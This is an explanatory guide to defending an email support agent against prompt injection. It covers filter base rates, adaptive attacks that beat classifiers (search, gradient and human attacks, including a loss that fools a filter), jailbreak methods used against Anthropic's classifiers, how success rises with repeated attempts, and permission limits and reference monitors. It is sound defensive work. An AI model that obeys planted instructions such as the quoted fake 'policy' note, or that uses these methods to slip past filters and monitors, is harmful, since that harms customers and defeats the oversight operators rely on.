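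A filter's score is rarely a true probability for the mail it will check. Suppose the shop's filter was trained on a collection in which half the items were attacks, and a score of 0.9 there meant a 90% chance of an attack, or odds of nine to one. In mail with one attack per 10,000 messages, the same evidence gives odds of about nine in 10,000, or a probability of 0.09%. If the shop applied the formula to the raw score, it would hold email that is almost certainly harmless.

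### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large service receives one million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks. If its filter misses 10% of the attacks, it catches 90. The number of false alarms depends on the share of the 999,900 harmless requests that the filter flags.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the shop's test | 90 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
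| 0.5% | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |

So even when a filter correctly passes 99.5% of harmless requests, more than 98% of its alarms are false. The table also overstates how well the stricter settings perform, because raising the threshold normally lets more attacks through. Fomin's probe caught 60.4% of planted injections at a false positive rate of 3% but only 20.5% at 0.4%.

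At a false positive rate of 0.5%, automatic blocking would turn away about 5,000 legitimate requests to stop 90 attacks. A service might accept this if an attack could cause irreversible harm, or if a block only delayed the user, but a support desk could not keep turning away 5,000 customers a day. Warning staff wouldn't help much either, because they would see about 57 alarms for each real attack and would probably learn to dismiss them. At 0.05%, they would see between six and seven, few enough to make the warnings worth reading. Logging is practical at the highest false positive rates because it doesn't affect the customer. It doesn't stop the first attack, but staff may find from the log that one sender caused 30 alarms in an hour.

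Email volume matters as well as the false positive rate. If the shop gets 2,000 emails a day and the same share are attacks, a 0.5% false positive rate means ten false alarms a day, and the classifier catches a real attack every five or six days. One employee could read all the flagged emails before the agent does. When someone targets the shop, a much larger share of the alarms are real, so a sudden jump in alarms deserves attention even if most are normally false.

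### Cascades, speed and cost

In a cascade, a filter that uses little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious or uncertain items to a second filter that uses more. Suppose the large service sends its 5,090 alarms to a second filter, which clears 95% of the false ones and confirms 90% of the real ones. This leaves about 250 false alarms and 81 real ones, so roughly a quarter of the remaining alarms are real. The calculation optimistically assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but the second may well flag many of the same harmless emails as the first.

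*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested a cascade in which probes scored every conversation and sent uncertain cases to a language model. The cascade performed almost as well as Llama-3.3-70B, the best language model it was compared with, while using a fraction of the computation. A weaker model combined with a probe did better than either alone. However, humour or surrounding harmless text could lower the probes' scores for dangerous content. An attack that the first filter scores as clearly harmless never reaches the second check, so the shop should also send a random sample of cleared emails to the second check.

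OpenAI runs a cascade internally, in which small, fast classifiers choose the content that its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, will assess. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs while the user is already receiving the answer, and OpenAI can intervene if it finds a problem. The shop could check a long reply on a web page this way, but it can't take back an email or a refund, so it has to finish checking those before they go out.

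Published timings of filters vary widely, and most come from researchers promoting a rival filter. Ahmed and colleagues report 37.6 milliseconds for Reflex-Guard and 255 for Llama Guard 2. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.71 seconds for Llama Guard, 4.77 for WildGuard and 11.90 for GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before deciding. The unprotected model took 0.86 seconds to answer. They also report 10.28 seconds for Prompt Guard, which is so slow for a small classifier that the set-up may have been faulty. *RealGuard* (2026) reports about 68 milliseconds for a filter with 8 billion parameters that gives its label directly. Hardware and software evidently matter as much as the filter, so the shop should time its own system.

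Filters for retrieved documents differ even more in speed. On an ordinary desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured 19 milliseconds per query for one that detects groups of similar documents, about half a second for one that measures how predictable the text is, and more than seven seconds for one that compares documents for contradictions. In the robot benchmark, which was not designed to promote any one filter, the slowest filter made safe tasks take about 20 times as long.

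These times affect the cost of running a classifier. At 0.71 seconds each, checking a million requests one after another would take 197 hours of graphics-processor time. Handling that many every day would require nine processors, each running for about 22 hours a day. Checking only the 5,090 requests flagged by a cheap filter would take one hour. For prompted models, the cost also depends on the model chosen. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well models apply a written policy, found that GPT-5.5 scored highest, but that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 performed comparably for much less, and Gemini-3.5-Flash cost the least of the leading models tested.

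### How filters do on unfamiliar data

All these calculations assume that the filter performs as well on real traffic as it did in its test. Fomin tested that assumption for probes. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 items in total, of which 47% were attacks, including jailbreaks, planted injections and attempts to extract passwords. Classifiers are usually trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest. Fomin instead trained the probe on 17 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset in turn.

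He measured the results with the AUC, the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the usual method gave an AUC of 0.996, but this fell to 0.912 on datasets left out of the probe's training. Across four models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165. The drop was also hard to predict. In one dataset of poisoned tool results, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

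A likely reason is that, under the usual method, a classifier can identify which dataset an item came from. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier that has learned to recognise a particular company's old emails can label them all harmless without having learned anything about attacks. Fomin could identify an item's dataset from the model's activations with up to 96.6% accuracy. But removing the features that looked most like such shortcuts barely changed the results, so he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. Seven standard remedies didn't eliminate the drop.

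He also compared his probe with ready-made filters, always testing the probe on unseen datasets. The table gives the share of each attack type they detected.

| Filter | Planted injections | Jailbreaks | Harmful requests | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 48.5% | 36.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4% | 28.9% | 97.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI Guard v2 | 8.0% | 73.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
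| Deepset v2 | over 99.9% | 96.6% | 99.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with a simple prompt | 7.1% | 60.0% | 85.8% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 66.7% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 6.8% |

Llama Guard 3 is good at detecting harmful requests, which its developers trained it to do, but poor at detecting planted injections, so it would be the wrong filter for a shop trying to stop the white text in the PDF. The probe's results also varied widely around its 6.8% average. It flagged 0.4% of one set of harmless questions but 17.4% of the ordinary business emails from Enron, the dataset most like a support desk's inbox. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, so the shop has a strong reason to set its threshold on its own mail and to check it again as that mail changes. Fomin's test also does not measure how well filters work against attackers who adapt to them, the threat that Anthropic's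 Constitutional Classifiers address.

A filter can have a perfect AUC and still miss every attack if its threshold is too high. Suppose every attack scores between 0.2 and 0.4 and every harmless item scores below 0.1. The AUC is 1 because every attack ranks above every harmless item, but with a threshold of 0.5 the filter catches none of the attacks. Kumar and Sahaym found something close to this in filters against retrieval poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to a collection that a model searches before answering. They trained a filter that caught all the poisoned documents in a medical collection, then padded those documents to normal length with shuffled words. The AUC was still 0.953, but at its fixed threshold the filter missed 98.6% of the padded documents. It had learned to give short documents higher scores, so the padding lowered their scores. With a threshold that allowed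 5% false positives, it would have missed 32.1%.

That filter was their own. A different classifier using the same features missed none of the padded documents, so the collapse is not inevitable. Published filters had trouble too. A widely used attack copies the victim's question to the start of each poisoned document. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted that copy, the miss rate of their version of the RAGuard filter rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. They used only 40 test questions per collection, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, 12 gave no false positive rate for the threshold in use. A buyer who sees only an AUC or a detection rate should ask for both error rates at one stated threshold.

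### Making a filter block harmless requests

Harmless messages can accidentally set off a filter. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for filters that handle text, images and sound, found these filters too sensitive to superficial wording. In *COGNIT-Guard*, adding words about crime and punishment to neutral questions raised an untuned model's false alarms by 84.2%. A filter with this problem might block a customer's complaint that her lamp's cable "could have killed someone", which the shop urgently needs to read.

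An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photos in ways they describe as imperceptible and tested them on four open image filters. The filters flagged 76% to 86% of the altered photos as unsafe, depending on the filter and the set of photos, even though the researchers hadn't known what requests would accompany them. The researchers could also steer a filter towards flagging photos for a particular reason, such as violence. Compressing or blurring the photos helped only a little, and the attack still worked more than 60% of the time.

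Someone could post such photos online and wait for other people to use them. For example, a rival could put an altered picture of a lamp on a public site. If a customer attached it to her complaint, the filter would block her email and she wouldn't know why. If this happened often, the shop might turn the filter off, which would help an attacker who wanted to get something else past it.

To carry out the attack, Shi and colleagues needed the filter's internal weights, which anyone can download if the filter is open. Fewer than 4% of the altered photos fooled a filter other than the one they were made for. If the shop uses an open image filter, it can therefore run flagged photos through a filter from a different developer and have staff check those on which the two disagree. It should also never close a customer's account solely because a filter flagged a photo.

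## How filters hold up against attackers who adapt

The filters in Fomin's test lost accuracy on unfamiliar data even though nobody was trying to fool them. Published results on deliberate attacks appear to conflict. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked twelve defences, including four filters, and beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack one of its own filters, and in the latest round, about 1,700 hours of attacks turned up one serious weakness. The results differ largely because the attackers had to achieve different things in each test.

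### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026) covers four types of defence. For most of the defences chosen, the originally reported attack success rates were close to zero.

| Type | Defences | How they work | Main result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark off parts of the prompt, repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or add a safety prompt that an optimiser has tuned | Over 95% success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% against RPO |
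| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% against MetaSecAlign, 100% against the others |
| Filters | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Classify text with a separate model | 71% against PIGuard, at least 90% against the others |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 95% against MELON |

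The MELON defence runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text, and MELON raises an alarm. The search attack got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the method. Once the attacker had a description of it, the attacker wrote instructions that told the agent to ignore them when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

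Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. A gradient attack uses the model's internals to calculate which tokens to change. They consider such attacks unreliable and tried one only on RPO. In their reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes an attack, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. They ran 32 of these sessions per target and used the scores to retrain the attacking model. The search attack keeps a pool of attack texts and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, with up to 800 queries to the defended system. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

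The four filters faced the search attack and the human competitors. The search used 80 AgentDojo cases, and it received each filter's confidence score as feedback. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Filter | Legitimate tasks completed | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
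| Prompt Guard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard had a perfect result against the fixed attack and did best against the search, but it stopped the agent from doing nearly half of its legitimate work. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its small advantage if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. The median understates the effort because it leaves out the cases where the search never succeeded, but a fraudster could still send the shop 46 emails in an afternoon.

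Attack success also depends on the model behind the filter. With GPT-5 Mini and no filter, the fixed attack never worked, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Adding Prompt Guard left that figure at 75%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%.

Many of the successful texts don't look like attacks. One note that got past the Protect AI filter said that, under a new company policy, anyone who reschedules a meeting must also delete a certain tracking file. To recognise this as an attack, a filter would need information showing that the company has no such policy. A filter that flagged every mention of a policy or procedure would block a lot of ordinary office mail.

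People did better still. In the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because it sets the combined results of many competitors against a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them, and two others did worse than the search. The competitors didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence protected it.

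Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% succeeded on any model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded when Prompt Guard was on and 9.3% when it was off. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The difference probably comes from who submitted which attacks, so success rates per submission in an open contest are weak evidence of how well a defense works.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its original benchmark, so their results can't be used to rank the twelve defences. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They say that stacking several filters didn't stop their attacks either, but they give no figures. They also left out designs that set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail against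 those in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore of little use for judging architectural controls, one of which withstood an adaptive attack by Narisetty and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters as an easy way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

### An earlier test with full access

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already beaten eight injection defences, with success rates above 50% against every one. Three of the eight were filters. The attack adds a string of tokens to the planted instruction and changes it step by step until the agent is likely to obey. If there is a filter, the string must also fool that, so the attacker minimises a combined loss:

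α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to start the attacker's action, and L_detect is low when the filter is likely to classify the text as harmless. α sets their relative weight. When the agent and the filter tokenized text differently, Zhan and colleagues alternated between lowering L_attack and lowering L_detect.

The method worked very well against Protect AI's filter, which caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other. Another filter looked for gibberish by flagging text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It caught 65% of the ordinary optimised strings, but only 1% when Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that builds more readable strings.

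This attacker had advantages that the shop's fraudster lacks, such as access to the internal weights of both the agent's model and the filter. The models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the test used only 100 cases. Even with no defence, one of the agents obeyed just 9% of the original attacks, so the optimised strings were overcoming the model's own resistance as well as evading the defences. Zhan and colleagues didn't test combinations of defences or measure how each one affected normal use.

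### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best published evidence for filters comes from Anthropic's tests of its own Constitutional Classifiers, for which it also chose the forbidden questions and graded the answers. Anthropic built the classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. It worries about these because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell whether the instructions for each step are correct.

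*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained from a "constitution", a written list of what they should allow and block. High-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers in each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, while another prompted model generates new attacks. The researchers train the filters on the results, plus a large set of harmless text to reduce false alarms. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the list and generate new training data.

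The 2025 system had an input filter and an output filter. After every token of the reply, the output filter updated a score estimating whether the complete reply would be harmful, and it cut the reply off if the score crossed a threshold. The user could therefore start reading before the model had finished writing.

Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got all ten answered with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a real product. One report seemed to succeed, but Anthropic found that a bug was sending up to 128 more tokens after the filter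 had flagged the answer, a fault that testing the filter alone would miss.

A second version was much less strict. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the computing required by 23.7%. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

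Anthropic then opened this kind of system to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held up for five days. By the end, four participants had answers to all eight questions. One had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another participant's method a borderline case. The 339 people who got past at least one question had spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with a harmless word such as "water".

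### The 2026 version

Further testing revealed two weaknesses, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across a long piece of code, so that the input filter detected only harmless fragments. They could also have the model answer in riddles or code words, which the output filter couldn't interpret without the question. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the conversation that led to it. If the question defines "food flavouring" as a chemical reagent, the classifier has that definition when it checks the answer.

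The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate filters. To reduce this cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a smaller classifier checked traffic first and passed about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe on the main model's activations does the first check.

Training a probe to judge unfinished replies is awkward, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to a weapon recipe. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and give the error at each token *t* a weight:

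w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score, τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe isn't penalized for giving the harmless opening low scores. A high-scoring token anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which suits a filter that cuts off the reply after a single alarm.

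The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

In the next table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The compute figures are relative to those for the separate filters.

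| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The probe system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of live traffic in which the filter ran in the background. The 87% reduction Anthropic reports is relative to the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper. Compared with the separate filters in the same table, the reduction is about a third.

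The cost savings are large and convincing. The improvement in security is less certain because the tests found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. If the probe system were only as secure as the separate filters, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as secure as the exchange classifier, that chance would be nearly 50%. The bounty rules and questions also changed between some of the tests.

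Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the 1,736 hours of attacks on the probe system. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

### Why the results differ

Nasr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent took one forbidden action, such as sending an email to a stranger. Anthropic's testers had to get detailed answers to every question on a list. Anthropic's prototype also failed by the easier standard, since at least four reports contained a half-detailed answer to even the question that was hardest to get answered. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, whereas a fraudster who wants one refund has to succeed at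 only one step.

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% when they wrapped the questions in one of the jailbreaks and to 49% with another. The drop in accuracy is a serious problem for someone following a dangerous recipe they can't check, but it matters far less to someone who wants an agent to call the refund function with an order number.

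A narrow topic also helps. Few people ask Claude how to purify a nerve agent, so a filter can be strict about that without bothering many users. Even there, Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. An injection filter at the shop can't be as strict, because a malicious refund request may match an honest one word for word.

Checking the output works better against dangerous recipes than against unwanted actions. A recipe has to appear in the reply in some form, even if it is encoded, whereas the function call for a fraudulent refund looks just like the call for an honest one. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty attacks, about 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter stopped three-quarters of the remaining attacks, leaving 0.5%.

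The filters also differ in size. Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, while Anthropic trained its classifiers from versions of Claude Haiku, a full language model. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently harder to beat and that more training data helped, so better injection filters are possible.

Limits on the number of attempts explain less of the difference, because testers in both programmes could try as often as they liked, and Anthropic's made hundreds of thousands of attempts. Feedback may matter more. Nasr's search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, and Anthropic's customers never see such a score. But the human competitors won without it, and participants in Anthropic's public challenge had a grader that showed them when an answer was detailed enough, which a real weapon-maker wouldn't have. A proper comparison would run Nasr's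 search against Anthropic's filter with the same eight questions, but neither team did that.

Account bans explain none of the difference. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only after the filter had blocked them at least three times, so those people evidently kept trying. In the public challenge, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and mentioned monitoring repeat offenders only as an option for real use. Bans might well add protection there, but they would protect the shop less, because a fraudster can quickly open another email account.

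The shop can therefore place some trust in a model vendor's filter for weapon recipes, because filters have done well at narrow tasks like this. It shouldn't rely on a filter to protect customers' addresses from instructions planted in an email, because the attacker can keep rewording the email and needs to succeed only once.

### Repeated attempts on the same model

Models resist some planted instructions even without a filter, and vendors publish the rates at which these attacks succeed. The success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

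The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers the test by the security company Gray Swan that produced the rates already quoted for that model, which is now old. Attackers reached a 63.0% success rate after a hundred attempts, whereas independent attempts would have given 99%. The attempts must therefore be correlated, so a target that has resisted many attacks is more likely than average to resist the next one.

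The success rates would be almost the same if attacks never worked on 37% of the targets and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of working on the other 63%. They would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34.1% after 10 and 63.0% after 100.

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent | With 37% of targets immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

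This doesn't prove that any target is immune. Other mixtures would fit the three numbers equally well, and some of the targets that have resisted so far might fail on the thousandth attempt. But it does show that a single average is a poor guide, because the average doesn't show which of the shop's tasks are in the weak group. The shop can find that out only by attacking each task many times.

Newer models do much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the following figures from a test that Anthropic published in July 2026:

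| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |

The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% after 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. The measured rates for both Claude models are again lower than they would be if the attempts were independent, even allowing for rounding.

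These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5, because they come from different benchmarks. Claude models had nearly saturated the older one, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. Anthropic developed the new one with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Because it draws on an existing collection of attacks, it may understate what an attacker could achieve by targeting Opus 5 specifically.

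The same model can also be much more vulnerable to attack in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in which all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%.

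Vendors have improved their safeguards for web browsing, where agents read untrusted pages. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. For Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. For Opus 5, the rate was zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is an excellent result, but Anthropic was testing its own product. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, zero successes in 129 scenarios would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

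The public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government institutes, is a less one-sided source. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% per attempt.

Buyers can't make this comparison for most models from the vendors' documents. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026, only Anthropic's showed how the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection test for Gemini. A company that uses OpenAI's or Google's models has to test repeated attempts itself.

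A hundred failed attempts are some evidence that a task is hard to attack, but correlation also means that an attack that works once will probably work again. The fraudster can send the successful email from a new address every day, or sell the wording to others, until the shop changes something. At a rate of 0.2%, 1,000 planted emails as strong as the benchmark's would produce about two successes, and each could be reused. The shop can reduce the number of attempts by slowing down senders whose messages repeatedly raise alarms. It also needs to find the first success quickly and limit the agent's permissions so that a successful attack does little damage.

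## Limiting permissions, execution and network access

An email that gets past every filter still can't make the agent do anything its tools and credentials don't allow. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs, and the shop can usually apply it without redesigning the agent. The shop should start with the limits that remove whole attack paths, since those need the least upkeep.

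### Seven limits, in order

First, the shop removes the tools it marked as unnecessary when it mapped the paths, such as those for cancelling orders and fetching web pages, so nobody has to write rules about when the agent may use them.

Next, the shop separates reading from writing. The agent gets a database login that can read orders but not change them, and a separate function handles refunds. File permissions for coding agents can be separated in the same way. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a read-only profile for Codex, the company's coding agent, and another that limits its edits to chosen folders. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an intermediate setting that lets the desktop agent Claude Cowork write to a folder but not delete from it.

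The shop then ties the agent's credentials to the current customer and conversation. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove that the text of a request can't establish who is entitled to what. Suppose a customer and an impostor send identical emails. A deterministic check that uses only the text must treat both alike, so it either helps the impostor or turns the customer away. The shop's software can also check who has logged in. It can then issue a token that opens only that customer's orders and expires after 15 minutes, so a stolen token is of little use. Agents that run code need more care, because the code can read any key stored in its environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends keeping credentials for other companies' services outside that environment, where a separate program called a broker adds them to approved requests.

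Caps on amounts and rates come fourth. At 2,000 emails a day, with refunds of up to $50 each, a fraudster with full control of the agent could cost the shop $100,000 in a day. Capping total refunds at $1,000 a day limits the loss to that amount. But the fraudster can use up the cap early in the day, and honest customers then have to wait for staff.

If the agent runs code, or opens files with software that may have flaws, the shop should run that work in a sandbox, which restricts the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The shop should combine the sandbox with a network allowlist, which lists the only addresses the agent's software may contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both file and network limits are needed. A compromised agent could send out any secret file it can read if its network access is not limited, and it could escape the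 sandbox and reach the network anyway if its file access is not limited.

Lastly, the shop makes changes reversible where it can. It can hold refunds until the next morning so staff have time to stop them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises Codex users to save their work often in a version control system, which lets them undo an agent's edits in small steps. Nobody can recall a sent email, so replies need stricter limits before they are sent.

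### The shop's policy

| Rule | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can look up orders, issue refunds, pick an account note from a menu and send replies. It has no other tools. | The cancelled chairs, and leaks through web requests | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| It can read orders but not change them. | A planted instruction to change a delivery address | A leak of something it has read |
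| It can open only the logged-in customer's orders, for 15 minutes. | The white text in the PDF that asks for someone else's address | A thief who has the customer's password |
| Refunds go only to the original payment method, up to $50 and never above what the customer paid. Staff decide on larger ones. | A refund to a stranger's card, or a very large one | A false story about a $40 lamp |
| A customer gets at most two automatic refunds a month, and the shop pays out at most $1,000 a day this way. | Endless reuse of one successful email | Slow fraud from many accounts |
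| Attachments open in a sandbox with no network access. | A file that attacks the program opening it | Planted instructions, which still reach the model as text |
| Replies go only to the email address on the account, without images or outside links. The agent's server can contact only the order system, the mail server and the model provider. | Data sent to a fraudster's mailbox or website | Abuse or a false promise sent to the customer |
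| Refunds wait until the next morning. | Mistakes that staff notice in the daily review | Fraud that looks like an ordinary complaint |

Some of these rules stop attacks that others miss. If an honest customer forwards an invoice in which a fraudster has hidden a request for her address, the limit on lookups doesn't help, because the agent is allowed to open her order. But the agent can reply only to her, so the fraudster doesn't get the address.

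The refund function also has to subtract earlier refunds from the order's total, or two $40 refunds for one $40 lamp would each pass the check.

### A monitor that the agent can't alter

A model may not follow these rules if the shop only puts them in the agent's instructions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge test cases. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and one treated the words "please execute this" as approval.

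The alternative is a reference monitor, software that checks actions against a policy before they take effect. Narisetty and colleagues list the three classic requirements: the monitor must check every action, be safe from tampering by anything it controls, and be small enough for people to verify.

At the shop, the monitor would run on its own server between the agent and the tools. The agent would have no password for the order database, because it could use one to bypass the monitor. It also couldn't write to the file that holds the policy. Jing's system has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, few enough for one careful person to read.

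Developers can fail the first requirement by starting the checks too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's code run before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project. The company fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it processes a project's settings.

Jing also measured how much a sandbox adds to a monitor, using 313 test cases. When actions ran without any checks, 98.3% of attacks succeeded. The policy checks alone reduced this to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. The complete system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, a high rate for a support desk. The 7.7% figure comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, the overall success rate was almost the same, but many individual attacks turned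 out differently. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than the results for individual attacks.

### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a reference monitor for tool calls that developers can add to existing agents. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. For a customer who writes about order 4711, the shop's rule might be:

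`allow issue_refund when order == 4711 and amount <= 50`

Progent lets the model issue a $40 refund on order 4711 but blocks one on order 4712, because it blocks calls by default when no rule matches. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it. After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, prompt the user, or return an error message so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

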